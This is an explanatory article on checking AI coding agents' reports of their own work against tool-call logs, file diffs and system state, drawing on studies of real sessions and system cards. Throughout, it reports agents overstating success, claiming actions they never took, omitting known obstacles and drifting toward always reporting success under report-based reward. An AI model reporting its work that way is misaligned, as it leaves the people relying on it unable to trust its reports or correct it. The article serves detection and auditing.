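# Which claims by AI agents can be verified from logs, diffs and system state

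## What an agent's report claims and what it means to check it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model uses tools to carry out a task. A person states a goal in ordinary language, such as fixing a bug in a company's accounting software, and the model works toward it step by step, opening and editing files, running commands, querying databases and operating applications. When it stops, it writes a report on what it did. Often nobody has watched the work, and people use the report to decide whether to accept it. An agent that resumes the job in a later session also starts from what the earlier one wrote down. In training, the report can influence how much reward the model receives.

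Researchers have begun to compare these reports with other traces of the work, such as command logs, file diffs and the final state of the database. The comparison is quick and close to conclusive for some claims, but it often cannot settle claims about causes, the future or the agent's own reasons.

Suppose that a company's software exports invoices with wrong totals, and that an agent has just finished repairing it. Its report (an invented one) reads:

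> I ran the migration. I changed only export.py and its test. All 212 tests pass. The invoice page shows the new total. I emailed the finance team. I reviewed all 40 files in the module. Nothing else calls the old function. The rounding change fixed the export. A backup exists and the migration can be rolled back. Exports will stay under two seconds next month. I chose this fix because it is the least invasive.

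A migration is a script that changes the structure or contents of a database, and the tests are small programs that each check one piece of the software's behavior. If a claim is one statement that somebody could check by itself, the report's eleven sentences contain more than eleven claims. In the second sentence, the agent claims that it changed two files and that it changed nothing else. In the ninth, it claims that a backup exists and that somebody could undo the migration. These two claims need separate checks because a backup can exist and still be useless for undoing the migration.

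### How an agent works and what it leaves behind

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that assembles its input, calls the tools and tracks state. The model only produces text. When that text contains a request to run a command, the harness runs the command and adds the output to the model's next input. This repeats until the model writes a final message or the harness ends the run.

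The trajectory is the time-ordered record of all this. Wang and colleagues write it as a sequence x₀, a₀, o₁, x₁, a₁, o₂, …, where each x is the state of the agent and its surroundings, each a is an action and each o is the result the agent observed. The report comes at the end of that sequence. The model generates it like any other text, and nothing in the basic loop checks it against the earlier actions and observations.

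Two findings by Wang and colleagues show how loosely an agent's report can be connected to what the agent did. In a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a particular colleague where some code was. It asked a different one, and for the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. In 26 of 58 failed runs of another system, Magentic-One, the model provider's content filter stopped the run, and the harness then emitted a final answer that no agent had written.

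A checker can compare the report with three kinds of evidence. The first is the tool-call log, which records each call with its arguments and result. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) distinguishes this log from the agent's plan and report, which the agent writes as text, because the log lists the calls the agent executed. To check "I ran the migration", a checker looks in the log for a call that contains the migration command and reads its result.

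A diff lists every line that differs between two saved states of a set of files, whichever program or person made the edit, so it is the natural evidence for a claim like "I changed only export.py and its test". Environment state means the files, databases, processes and application data that the agent can change. A checker inspects it directly, for example by loading the invoice page after the run and reading the total. This shows the state at the time of inspection, but usually not how it came about.

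These sources can support different conclusions even when all of them are accurate. For example, the log may show that a migration command ended without an error message while the database still lacks the new column. The claim "I ran the migration" is then correct, but a reader would be wrong to conclude from it that the database is up to date.

It also matters who writes each record. An agent with permission to run commands can sometimes write to the log's own files. A record is independent if the agent neither writes it nor can alter it. A log that the harness keeps outside the agent's reach comes much closer to that standard than notes the agent keeps about itself.

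### Why training cannot take the report's word

Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks many times, and a program or a second model scores each attempt. Training then makes high-scoring behavior more frequent, whether or not the developers intended that behavior.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 60 of 100 attempts, and the scoring program gives one point for every report of success. The agent earns 60 points if it reports accurately and 100 if it always reports success, for the same work. Training on that score pushes the model toward always reporting success, even if it has no intention to deceive.

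Yang, He and colleagues (2026) raise this concern in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* and point to an observed case. In a system called Qwen-AgentWorld, a model simulating tool outputs learned to insert assurances of success into them, and its scores from a judging model rose without any gain in accuracy. This is indirect evidence, since the simulator was not reporting on its own work. Some judges are also harder to sway. Yang and colleagues cite tests by Zheng and colleagues in which fixed, persuasive answers with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons, although more structured attacks did better. How much a model gains from empty assurances therefore depends on the judge, and training will keep testing any resistance that the trainer relies on.

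Computing the task score from the log, the diff or the environment state is safer, because the agent's final message then has no effect on the score.

### Three verdicts, and what to fix before looking

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) explains what such a check requires. It covers claims that organizations make about their agents, such as "a person approves every external email", and adapts its method from professional auditing. Before accepting an engagement, an auditor asks whether suitable criteria exist and whether the necessary evidence can be obtained. The method also applies to claims that agents write about themselves, with one adjustment.

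Zhao and colleagues call a claim auditable when the checker has specified four things before reaching a verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the required records and who writes each one, and the decision rule. An agent's report seldom cites a policy, so the checker specifies the exact statement being tested instead.

"I emailed the finance team" shows why the preparation is needed. The statement could mean that the agent sent one message to one person in the department, or that a message reached everyone on the department's mailing list. A checker might settle on the following:

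- **Statement:** an email about the export reached every address on the finance list.
- **Scope:** the time from the start of this run to the final message.
- **Records and writers:** the tool-call log, which the harness writes, and the delivery log, which the mail server writes.
- **Decision rule:** the claim is supported if the delivery log holds a matching message for every address, contradicted if that log is complete for the period and lacks one, and undecidable in any other case.

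Someone who reads the logs before deciding exactly what an agent's claim means can nearly always find an interpretation that makes the claim true or one that makes it false.

Zhao and colleagues define the three verdicts for claims of the form "every action in scope met the condition". One authenticated exception contradicts such a claim, even if half of the other records are missing. To support the claim, the checker needs evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and all of those actions must meet the condition. If the evidence does neither, the claim is undecidable, and the checker names the record that would have been needed. When the violation is itself an absence, such as a permission that nobody gave, the record in which the permission should appear must be complete for the relevant period. Otherwise, the permission may have been given but not recorded.

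Their worked example, which uses records made up for teaching, produces all of these outcomes. A firm requires that every external email with an attachment fall under a permission that a signed-in person approved in advance. For one email, the recipient and a digital fingerprint of the attachment match across the agent's log, the authorization server's log and the mail gateway's log, so that email met the policy. For another, the agent's log contains a confirmation from the chat window, but the authorization server's log, which is complete for the period, contains no permission. That one email contradicts the claim that the policy was met all month. A third email has no permission in the agent's log either, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage, so no one can determine whether that email met the policy.

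Signatures can show that nobody has altered the entries in a log (its integrity), but not that the log includes every relevant event (its completeness). In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes's (2026) study of decision records, a false record could pass every mechanical check on its form. Calling a statement "supported" therefore means that the named records bear it out if their writers are trustworthy, which is a weaker claim than calling it "true".

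### False, unsupported and missing statements

If the agent writes "All 212 tests pass" and the log shows 209 passes and three failures on the same version of the code, the claim is false. If the agent ran only the tests for export.py, and those passed, the claim is unsupported, though the remaining tests may well pass too. Yang and colleagues count both as unfaithful reporting but distinguish them, noting that missing support does not by itself show that a statement is false.

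They also don't label a claim unfaithful just because a test is absent, and they leave the claim unresolved when the evidence is unavailable. The verdict "undecidable" covers two different situations. The agent may have asserted more than it had found out, which is a fault in the report, or it may have had good grounds that the surviving records no longer show, which is a fault in the record-keeping. A checker can often settle a claim about tests by running the other tests, but can't do the same for an event that left no trace.

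An omission is harder to catch than either. The invoice agent might, for example, notice that exports in foreign currencies still fail and leave this out of its report. A checker who takes the eleven sentences one at a time may find nothing wrong. To find the omission, the checker has to list what happened from the records and decide which events the report should have mentioned, which requires a standard of relevance that the records do not supply. Penalizing only false claims can lead to more omissions, since the easiest way to avoid false claims is to make fewer claims. Yang and colleagues warn of this effect.

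The accuracy of a report is also separate from the success of the task. An agent can fail and describe the failure accurately, or repair the export correctly and misstate how many files it read. Yang and colleagues propose that evaluators score the two separately. To test whether an evaluator does so, they suggest pairing the same work records with an overstated report, a faithful one, and one hedged so heavily that it denies real progress. The task score should be identical for all three, but the reporting scores should differ. They report no results for this proposal yet.

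### How often reports go wrong in real sessions

The most detailed evidence on unfaithful reports also comes from Yang and colleagues. They used SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents on public software projects, logged with the developers' consent. The study has two parts with separate samples, and the numbers from one do not apply to the other.

For the first part, they began with 1,221 passages that Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had labeled as inaccurate self-reporting in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. To get reliable instances, they kept only passages in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported, which left 395 claims. They excluded 56 of these because the records did not establish the relevant state of the work, and classified the other 339 into four categories. The examples in the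 table apply these categories to the invoice case.

| Category | Claims | Share | What goes wrong | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 | 69.3% | The agent announces completion or working behavior that the records do not establish | "The export is fixed", when it still fails for credit notes |
| Misreported observations | 45 | 13.3% | The agent misdescribes a measurement, an action or the outcome of a check | "All 212 tests pass", when the log shows 209 passes |
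| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | 12.4% | The agent presents an unproven cause as established, or gives a wrong rule about how the software behaves | "Rounding caused the error", when nothing isolated rounding as the cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 | 8.3% | The agent credits real work or results to the wrong source, object or version | A test run from before the last edit, offered as proof of the final version |

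The shares add up to more than 100% because one claim can fall into several categories. Within the largest category, the most common fault was claiming that work was complete when a required part was missing (110 claims). In another 71, the software did not handle a condition that the agent had promised it would handle, and in 56 the agent treated an intermediate result, such as a successful edit, as proof that everything worked. The inaccurate claims often appeared alongside real edits and passing checks, and agents did not typically invent work outright.

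These shares cover only errors that a user noticed and an agent conceded. Users notice that a feature still fails the next time they try it, but they may never notice a wrong count of files, so the method probably overrepresents exaggerated claims of success relative to errors that are harder to spot. The size of this bias can't be determined from this sample.

For prevalence the authors drew a fresh random sample of 500 sessions and took one report from each where they could. After they had removed sessions without a suitable report, 435 remained. One author compared the claims in each report with the conversation and tool records that preceded it, and another verified the labels. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports, or 37.24%. Of these, 62 contained a single such claim and 100 contained two or more. (The authors also used these labels to evaluate an automatic detector.)

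Over a third is a high figure, and it avoids the selection described in the first part because reports counted whether or not a user complained. But the sample has other limits. Developers who opt in to public logging are early adopters, and private company code is absent. Sessions whose output the developer abandoned may have left no log, in which case failures would be underrepresented. Claims that Yang and colleagues could not resolve do not count toward the 162, but the reports that contain them remain in the 435. They present the result as a description of the sampled reports, not as an estimate for the whole collection.

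When a user objected, fixing the problem took an average of 4.29 more user turns (median three) and a median of 5.57 minutes of recorded agent time.

Tang and colleagues studied far more material with a less precise method. They collected 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects and used a language model to extract every episode in which a developer visibly pushed back against the agent. A second pass removed records that the conversation did not support, leaving 16,118 episodes. Human reviewers judged 93% of a sample of these to be genuine. In 22.58% of the episodes, the agent had misreported the status of its work, typically by claiming success too early. Because this figure is a share of developer complaints, it does not directly measure how many sessions or reports contain a false claim, and it omits false claims that no developer noticed. The two studies are also not independent, because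 Yang and colleagues took their admitted cases from Tang and colleagues' annotations.

Tang and colleagues report that inaccurate self-reporting rose as a share of all episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, while episodes of every kind became less frequent per user turn. But the rise was not statistically significant when they analyzed code-editor and command-line sessions separately. Command-line sessions had a higher share of inaccurate self-reporting (26.66% against 20.36%) and made up more of the later data, so the shift toward them may explain part of the rise.

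In about 48% of the misreporting episodes in this study, the annotators could not determine the cause from the log. They could tell that the claim was wrong, but not whether the agent had misread an output, guessed, or concealed something it had noticed, so the evidence does not support calling all of these episodes lies.

### What the developers' own tests measure

AI companies publish a system card with each major model, a document of test results on capabilities and safety. Several recent cards include tests of dishonest reporting. In these tests, unlike in the studies of real sessions, the developer sets up a situation in which something has gone wrong and observes whether the model admits it.

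Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a test in which a model summarizes a coding session with failing tests and unfinished features. According to a summary by Digital Applied (2026), the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries in 65.2% of cases, Fable 5 in 4.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 3.7%. Fable 5's rate is not comparable with the 37.24% from SWE-chat and does not show that the problem has nearly gone. The test measures how often a model hides failures that are in plain view, whereas many of the SWE-chat claims were wrong because the agent had never checked.

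The same card gives some evidence that unchecked claims persisted. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) reports that Anthropic examined 886 sessions of internal use of Mythos 5 and described recurring failures, including skipping verification steps that required almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts. In a September card, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more willing to assert things it knows to be false when instructed to. The June percentages also describe models that are no longer the newest, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) dates from November 9.

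OpenAI has moved toward testing omissions. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, lists tests of deception in coding and of behavior when a search tool is broken. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November 17, has a section on "blocker deception", which covers obstacles that the model met but didn't mention. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays OpenAI's finding that both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when they reported their work.

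## Claims that an action was carried out: matching against tool-call logs

"I ran the migration" is one of the easiest claims in the invoice report to check. The checker finds the call in the log, reads its result, compares its arguments with the claim, and looks at when it ran.

### Matching one claim to one call

Suppose a search of the log for "migrate" finds three calls. In one the agent printed the migration script, in another it previewed the changes, and in the last it ran `python migrate.py --database staging`. Only the last can support the claim that the agent ran the migration. The search can also find nothing even though the migration ran, for instance if the agent ran `make setup` and that command started the script.

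The arguments matter because of the word "staging". A staging database is a copy on which developers try out changes, so if the user wanted the live database migrated, the agent's sentence is accurate but misleading. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a case from a running system in which an agent reported searching the Montreal region, but its call named Ashburn. The study's software compares the agent's account with calls that other programs intercepted, looking for reported steps without a matching call and calls that the agent never reported.

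The checker should next look at the command's exit status, which by convention is 0 for success. It should also read the printed output, because when an agent feeds one command's output into another, many shells return only the last command's status. If a migration fails and the next command successfully formats the error message, the status can still be 0.

The order of the calls matters too. If the agent edited the migration script after running it, the database does not reflect the final version. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar check on a personal assistant that had to consult a bank account before reporting a spending total. The checker finds the account lookup and the reporting step in the log and compares their positions. The finished document can't show which came first, since it would look the same if the agent had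 written the total before consulting the account.

### Requested, ran, returned, worked

A reader can take "I ran the migration" to mean any of four things, and each needs more evidence than the one before.

| Proposition | Where a checker looks | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent requested the migration | The call in the log | The harness refuses the call, or a person declines to approve it |
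| The migration ran | The result paired with the call | It stopped halfway with an error |
| It returned success | The exit status and the output | The script skipped the change and returned 0 anyway |
| It had the intended effect | The database itself | A later action undid it |

The log can verify at most the first three, and even a request can be missing from it. *Hearsay* (2026) found no logged request for 37 of 412 calls that a model sent through the SWE-agent harness.

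The second proposition has a less obvious weakness, which is that quotation marks, backslashes and line breaks in a command can change before it reaches the program that does the work. The harness first passes the command to a shell, the program that interprets typed commands, and the shell passes it on. The log records only the text the model sent and the result that came back, so it doesn't show these changes.

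Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, measured how often this happens by resending 47,828 shell calls from the Windows sessions of six developers at one company. The calls took the same path as before, but ended at a harmless program that only recorded what arrived. In 1,199 calls (2.5%), the recorded command would have done something different from what the model had written. The rate was 12.0% among calls through Claude Code's Bash tool that carried code, escape sequences or long text. In 535 of the 663 calls where the path had altered backslashes, the wrong action ran without any error.

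How often commands are altered before they run depends heavily on the platform. On Linux, four harnesses that passed the command to the shell as a single argument altered none of 1,779 calls. But on a Windows setup known to alter commands, 13 models each wrote a correct command to save a code change with a message containing quotation marks, and the intended message was saved in only one of 39 runs. In 19 of the runs, the agent claimed success although the task had failed. Comparing those claims with the logged commands would not have revealed the failures.

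The SWE-chat study by Yang and colleagues has an example, similar to the invoice case, of an action that succeeded without having its intended effect. A user reported missing database tables. The agent added calls that were supposed to create them and wrote that the tables would now exist. After a restart the same errors appeared, because the routine discarded every piece of database code that began with a comment, and all of them did. The log would have confirmed that the agent made the edits, but finding the fault takes a read-back, which is a fresh query of the database after the action.

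### Commands that return without acting

Agents generally act as if each tool call will return within a reasonable time with its work finished. *RECEIPT* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) calls this the return assumption and tests it on commands that ask a question before they act, such as whether to delete a file. No person is there to answer. If the harness has closed the program's input, the program reads an end-of-file signal and falls back on a default. If the input is open, the program waits until a time limit stops it.

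They ran 156 such commands with closed input:

| Outcome | Commands |
|---|---|
| Failed with an error status | 81 |
| Worked normally | 31 |
| Returned 0 without doing what the command asked | 18 |
| Hung | 14 |
| Acted without the confirmation they would have asked for | 12 |

The 18 silent failures are 11.5% of a set of commands chosen because they prompt for input, so the rate for ordinary commands must be much lower. But the setting is common, since seven of the eight harnesses tested close the input when no terminal is attached.

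In one test task, a migration script found an unexpected column and asked whether to rebuild the database. With its input closed, the script went ahead, dropped the database and returned 0. The agent reported that the rows were still present. A checker matching "I ran the migration" against that log would find the right command and a successful exit status, and mark the claim as supported.

Processes can also die after their call has returned. In a test with Claude Code, a subagent (a second agent to which the main one delegates part of the job) started a background process that needed 150 seconds. The process ended after two to six seconds, when the subagent finished, and nobody was notified. Calls that the harness stops at a time limit are easier to spot, and they were rare in the developers' own sessions (81 of 52,953 shell calls). The log entry for such a call supports the claim that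 the action was requested, but the action may have happened only in part or not at all.

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues propose reading from the operating system what each process is waiting for and passing that to the agent. In 225 runs by five models on tasks with a hidden question, claims of success that the final state contradicted fell from 34 to 9. The models were older open ones, such as Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, and stronger models may handle the questions better. More important for log matching, a classifier trained on the text of the trajectories caught only 6 of the 34 false claims when it flagged a tenth of the runs.

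### Signed tool receipts

A checker also needs some assurance that a log entry is genuine. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, proposes that the harness write a signed receipt for every call it executes. The receipt holds an identifier, the tool's name, a hash of the input and one of the output, the number of results, some extracted facts (such as the sender of an email), the time and the duration. A hash is a short code computed from data, and in practice any change to the data changes the code. The signature is

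HMAC-SHA256(id | tool_name | input_hash | output_hash | timestamp_ms, secret key).

An HMAC is a hash that also depends on a secret key, so nobody without the key can produce a valid one. The harness keeps the key, and the model sees only the receipt's identifier and the tool's output. Since the same key both makes and checks HMACs, an outside auditor who can verify a receipt could also forge one, and anyone without the key has to trust whoever holds it.

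When the agent answers the user, it tags each factual claim with the type of source behind it and a receipt identifier. If the verifier finds no receipt with that identifier, the agent invented the call. Otherwise, the verifier checks the receipt's signature and compares the claim with the recorded count and facts. For example, a claim of "five emails from Alice" fails if the receipt records three.

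Basu writes that any change to the result count invalidates the signature, but the printed formula leaves out the count, the extracted facts and the duration. If the software follows the formula, a receipt with an altered count would still pass the signature check, and the verifier would compare the agent's claim with an unprotected number. This matters more for an agent that can change files on the same machine than for a model that can only write text, which has no access to the stored receipts. A checker who has kept the full output can still verify the count by confirming that the output matches its signed hash and counting the results again. The receipt alone isn't enough, because the output can't be reconstructed from its hash. Signing the missing fields too would solve the problem.

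Basu tested the system on 1,800 constructed scenarios in four languages. Of these, 600 were clean and 1,200 contained an injected error, with 200 scenarios for each of six kinds of error. The system detected 94.2% of fabricated calls and 87.6% of wrong counts, and it wrongly flagged 4% of the clean scenarios. Each fabricated call was a reference to an identifier that did not exist, which is about the easiest form for a lookup to catch. Basu acknowledges that agents' own errors may be subtler. The paper gives an overall detection rate of 91%, which doesn't match the average of about 87% across the six equally common kinds of error.

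An agent can also cite a genuine receipt that has nothing to do with its claim. To detect this, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, compute one hash over the claim, its position in the answer, the evidence it cites and the sequence of events that led up to it. When they moved claims, evidence or logs from one run to another, their verifier detected 1,275 of 1,280 substitutions. It caught 99.2% of misplaced claims, while a check that linked citations to logs only by run number caught 22.7%. A valid receipt does not show that the evidence supports the claim. A simple test of shared words accepted all 16 claims that they had written to mislead it, each with a valid receipt. They also assume that the program recording the events is trustworthy.

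### Claims with no call behind them

*Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (April 2025), by the nonprofit research laboratory Transluce, provided well-known early evidence of invented actions. OpenAI's o3 had no tool for running code in these tests, but it often claimed to have run code and defended the claim when challenged. In one conversation it said it had used a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT. Anyone who knew which tools the model had could refute such claims without a log. Current agents usually have the tools they mention, and an invented action is harder to notice among dozens of real ones.

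*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Obada Kraishan and Kulsawasd Jitkajornwanich, September 2026) compares agents' final reports with the logs of 5,851 SWE-chat sessions of real work, which contain 355,942 tool calls. One agent wrote "All tests pass" after a session in which it had searched test files but run no tests. Another reported that it had pushed its changes (uploaded them to the project's shared copy), but the log ended with a status check and contained no push. A third claimed to have created a pull request (a proposal to merge changes) but had only inspected existing automated checks. The human annotator marked all three claims as unsupported. To call them false, one would also have to assume that the logs were complete.

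The study's main measure is omission, the share of logged actions to which no claim in the report refers:

omission = 1 − (actions matched by at least one claim) / (all actions in the log).

The mean omission rate was 0.906 across the 5,115 sessions that had both a log and a usable report, so the average report referred to about 9% of the agent's actions. The rate is high mostly because reports are short. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. The method matches each claim to at most one action, so "I updated the twelve templates" counts as a reference to one edit. A report of four claims about 59 actions therefore can't score below 1 − 4/59, or about 0.93, however honest the agent is. Omission was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

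The verdicts on individual claims are a more serious problem. Rules that looked for a named file or command decided 45.2% of them, and a language model decided nearly all the rest. To test the model, the researchers judged 99 of the claims it had decided by hand, without seeing its answers. They found support in the log for 36, while the model had found support for 66. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.185. Because the model erred in the agents' favor, the researchers conclude only that the true share of unsupported claims is probably higher than its estimate of 35.3%. They consider the omission score safe because a lenient judge could only lower it. They are right about the effect of leniency, but the rule of one action per claim raises the score.

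Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that reports resembled the agent's original plan more closely the further the agent had strayed from it, with a correlation of 0.55 across 2,327 sessions. Part of this correlation follows from how their index is calculated. If every planned step appears in the log in the planned order, whatever a report shares with the plan it also shares with the log, so the index cannot rate the report as closer to the plan than to the log. Still, a claim that repeats a planned step is worth rechecking when the agent departed from the plan.

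### Checking a whole report

Matching one claim by hand takes minutes, and a long session may have hundreds of log entries. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) organizes these entries into a claim-to-evidence graph. The program copies the session transcript unchanged and joins each tool call and its result into one node. Files, plots and patches are also nodes. Labeled links record, for example, that a command produced a file, that a test checked it or that a result supports a claim. A reviewer can start at a sentence in the agent's report and follow the links back to the original records.

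In one of the two case studies, an agent added a route-finding function to NetworkX, a Python library for analyzing networks. In its final status, the agent mentioned one passing test run. The graph showed two separate runs: an earlier one that covered the function's main behavior, and a later one that covered a guard the agent had added for missing nodes. A reviewer could therefore see which test supported which part of the claim.

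The copied records are reliable for what they contain, but a language model draws the links, so a "supports" link may be wrong. Kim and colleagues describe the graph as an aid to auditing, with the records kept visible so that reviewers can check it. They did not measure how often the links are wrong.

Sanayei and colleagues separate the search for evidence from the verdict more fully. In their system, SAURON, one model looks for evidence and must cite its exact location in the log or environment state. A separate step fetches that passage and checks whether it supports the finding. If the location does not exist, the system rejects the finding. In a test on 637 pairs of sessions, one version in each pair contained an injected fault, such as a fabricated claim. SAURON detected 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean versions.

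Access to the log helped SAURON check what an agent did along the way. On 411 requirements of this kind, it scored 0.97 on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed failures and false alarms. Gandalf, a competing verifier that inspected the final state without the log, scored 0.90. However, SAURON has only two verdicts, and it counts a requirement as unmet if it cannot resolve it within its budget. It therefore gives the same label to claims that the log contradicts and claims that cannot be decided from the log.

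### Where matching breaks down

One log entry can cover hundreds of actions. If the agent writes a script called `fix_all.py` and runs it, the log shows only a single command and its output. If the agent claims the script ran a migration, the checker needs to know what the script contained at that moment and which branches it took. The checker can read the script if somebody saved that version. The software in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* records each shell command, with its arguments and time, before the command runs. But if a Python script changes a database directly, that change would not show up as a shell command.

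Delegation causes a similar problem. The main agent's log may contain only its request to a subagent and the summary that came back. If the main agent then says "I ran the migration", it is repeating the subagent's unchecked statement about its own work. The checker has to match the claim against the subagent's own log.

A third difficulty is that harnesses often shorten long output before passing it to the model, and they may cut the one line showing that a migration skipped a table. If the saved log is shortened in the same way, the checker also misses the line and should mark the claim that the migration succeeded as undecidable. If the full output is saved elsewhere, the checker can contradict the claim and also see that the agent never received the line.

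A matching log entry adds little evidence beyond the agent's own claim if the agent could have altered the log. Where the log is kept matters even when hashes protect its entries. Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment with 28 injected omissions and fabrications, in which a hash chain over the harness's log of its own activity flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28.

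## Claims about code edits: comparing files before and after

An edit leaves a changed file, while running a command may leave only a log entry. A checker can therefore test the claim "I changed only export.py and its test" without the agent's log, by comparing the files with a copy from before the run. The comparison also lists every file that a script rewrote, some of which may be missing from the log.

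### Saving the starting state

Most software projects keep their history in Git, a program that stores snapshots of the files, called commits. Before the run, the checker records the starting commit and saves the user's uncommitted edits so that they aren't mistaken for the agent's. After the run, the checker compares the files with this saved state. Comparing them with the latest commit is risky because the diff would be empty if the agent had committed its own work.

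The basic command, `git diff`, omits new files until someone registers them with Git. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* (2026) includes instructions for agents to register new files before they submit a patch. According to Git's manual, `git status` lists new files but leaves out ignored files unless the user adds `--ignored`. Ignored files are those Git is set to skip, such as caches, build output and often local settings. If an agent changed an ignored settings file, an ordinary diff would still seem to support a claim that it changed only the files it named. The `--ignored` option lists ignored files but doesn't show whether their contents changed, so the checker also needs hashes of them from before the run. Files outside the project folder need a separate snapshot.

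Some changed files are by-products. Running the tests may write a cache, which nobody would call an edit, so the checker should decide in advance whether "changed" includes generated files.

An agent's own record of its edits can't replace comparing the files before and after. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's checkpoints let a user undo edits made with the agent's file-editing tools, but they don't track files changed by shell commands and usually miss edits by subagents.

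A diff also doesn't show who made a change, which matters when several agents work on the same files. *Aegis OS* (2026), a system for running such agents side by side, keeps three versions of each file: the baseline, the live file and the agent's private copy. Differences between the baseline and the private copy are that agent's changes, while other differences in the live file came from someone else.

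### A short diff and three sentences about it

Suppose the comparison for the invoice agent produces this diff (line numbers omitted). Lines marked with a minus existed only before the run, and lines marked with a plus exist only after it.

```diff
--- a/export.py
+++ b/export.py
 from decimal import Decimal
+from money import round_cents

 def invoice_total(lines):
-    return sum(round(x.amount, 2) for x in lines)
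+    return round(sum(x.amount for x in lines), 2)

--- a/tests/test_export.py
+++ b/tests/test_export.py
+    assert invoice_total(LINES) == Decimal("10.02")

--- a/settings.py
+++ b/settings.py
-EXPORT_TIMEOUT = 30
+EXPORT_TIMEOUT = 60
```

| Sentence in the report | Verdict from the diff | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "I changed only export.py and its test." | Contradicted | settings.py changed too |
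| "`invoice_total` now rounds once, after adding up the lines." | Supported | The old line rounds each amount, and the new one rounds the sum |
| "Large exports no longer time out." | Undecidable | The time limit is longer, but the diff doesn't show how long an export takes |

A checker can verify claims about additions and removals the same way, but should search the whole project for a removed line because it may have moved to another file. Renames are less certain because Git infers them from the similarity between a deleted file and an added one, which it reports as a percentage. If the agent moved a file and then heavily rewrote it, Git may show a deletion and an unrelated addition.

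The claim "I made only the changes the fix needed" is harder to test than a claim about file names because the checker has to decide what the fix needed. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) offers one standard, which compares the agent's extra edits with those in a human solution to the same task and does not count imports, helper functions and type definitions that the target function uses. If the human solution left the timeout alone, doubling it would count as an extra edit.

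### Whether anything uses the new code

The first added line in the diff imports a function called `round_cents`, but no line calls it. If the agent had written "The export now uses the shared rounding function", the claim would be false, even though a text search would find the function's name in export.py.

A parser, which turns code into a tree of its parts, can show separately whether the code defines a function, whether a file imports it, and whether anything calls it. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) counts an existing function as reused only if the parsed code contains a call to it, and does not count a function that the agent has redefined locally under the same name. Finding a call is stronger evidence than finding none, because a parser may miss calls in which the program picks a function by name while it runs.

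Parsing also helps with renames inside a file. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) used RefDiff, which matches classes and methods across versions. In their illustration, an agent renames a method from `sum` to `total`. Comparing names alone suggests that the agent deleted one method and wrote another, but RefDiff links the two. Text diffs are still standard in code review, since reviewers usually want to see first which text changed, as *BDiff* (2025) points out.

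The SWE-chat study by Yang and colleagues describes a case similar to the unused `round_cents` import. An agent reported "7 locations updated" with a new tooltip, a small explanation that appears when a user points at something. One location was a button on a trend chart. The agent had created the tooltip component, imported it into the chart's file and added the explanatory text, but the button's code still ended after its icon and label, so the tooltip never appeared there. A checker that looked only for changed files would have counted this location as updated.

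Even a function that is called may have no effect. In *Real Computation or Merely Naming?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited an agent system whose documentation listed 25 modules with names such as "theory of mind" and "causal reasoning". They traced whether each module's result influenced what the program did or returned, and in 18 modules the result never reached any output. One module connected to four others but called none of them, and another contained a broadcast function with an empty body. Language-model agents produced the first-pass verdicts. The researchers did not measure how reliable these verdicts were, but they recorded line numbers so that others could recheck each one. For a claim such as "exports now use the new rounding", the checker should likewise trace the function's result to the exported file.

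### When the line changed but the behavior did not

Some diffs can't change what a program does. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) instructs agents to treat a patch as a failure if it changes only whitespace, comments or imports when the task requires a change in behavior. A parser can catch most of these cases.

Claims are harder to check when the agent makes a real change but the program bypasses it. In another of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent raised a service's default query limit from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see all the findings. But the page always requested 100 results, so the new default never applied. The diff would show that the agent had raised the default limit, but not that the user would see all the findings.

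Two edits that are each correct can also break the code when combined. *Aegis OS* gives the example of one agent renaming a function while another adds a call to the old name elsewhere in the file. The edits touch different lines, so they merge without a conflict. To catch such errors, the system can run a check such as a compiler on the merged copy before it changes the shared files.

For claims about behavior, the diff is mainly a guide to what to test. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) instructs a reviewing model to use the diff to see where the agent worked, and to treat every accompanying claim as a hypothesis to test by running the software. Whether the edit fixed the original fault is a separate question about causes.

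### Edits that the final diff hides

A diff between the start and end of a run omits any edit the agent made and then undid. An account that includes such an edit can accurately describe the agent's actions but mislead readers about the files it delivered.

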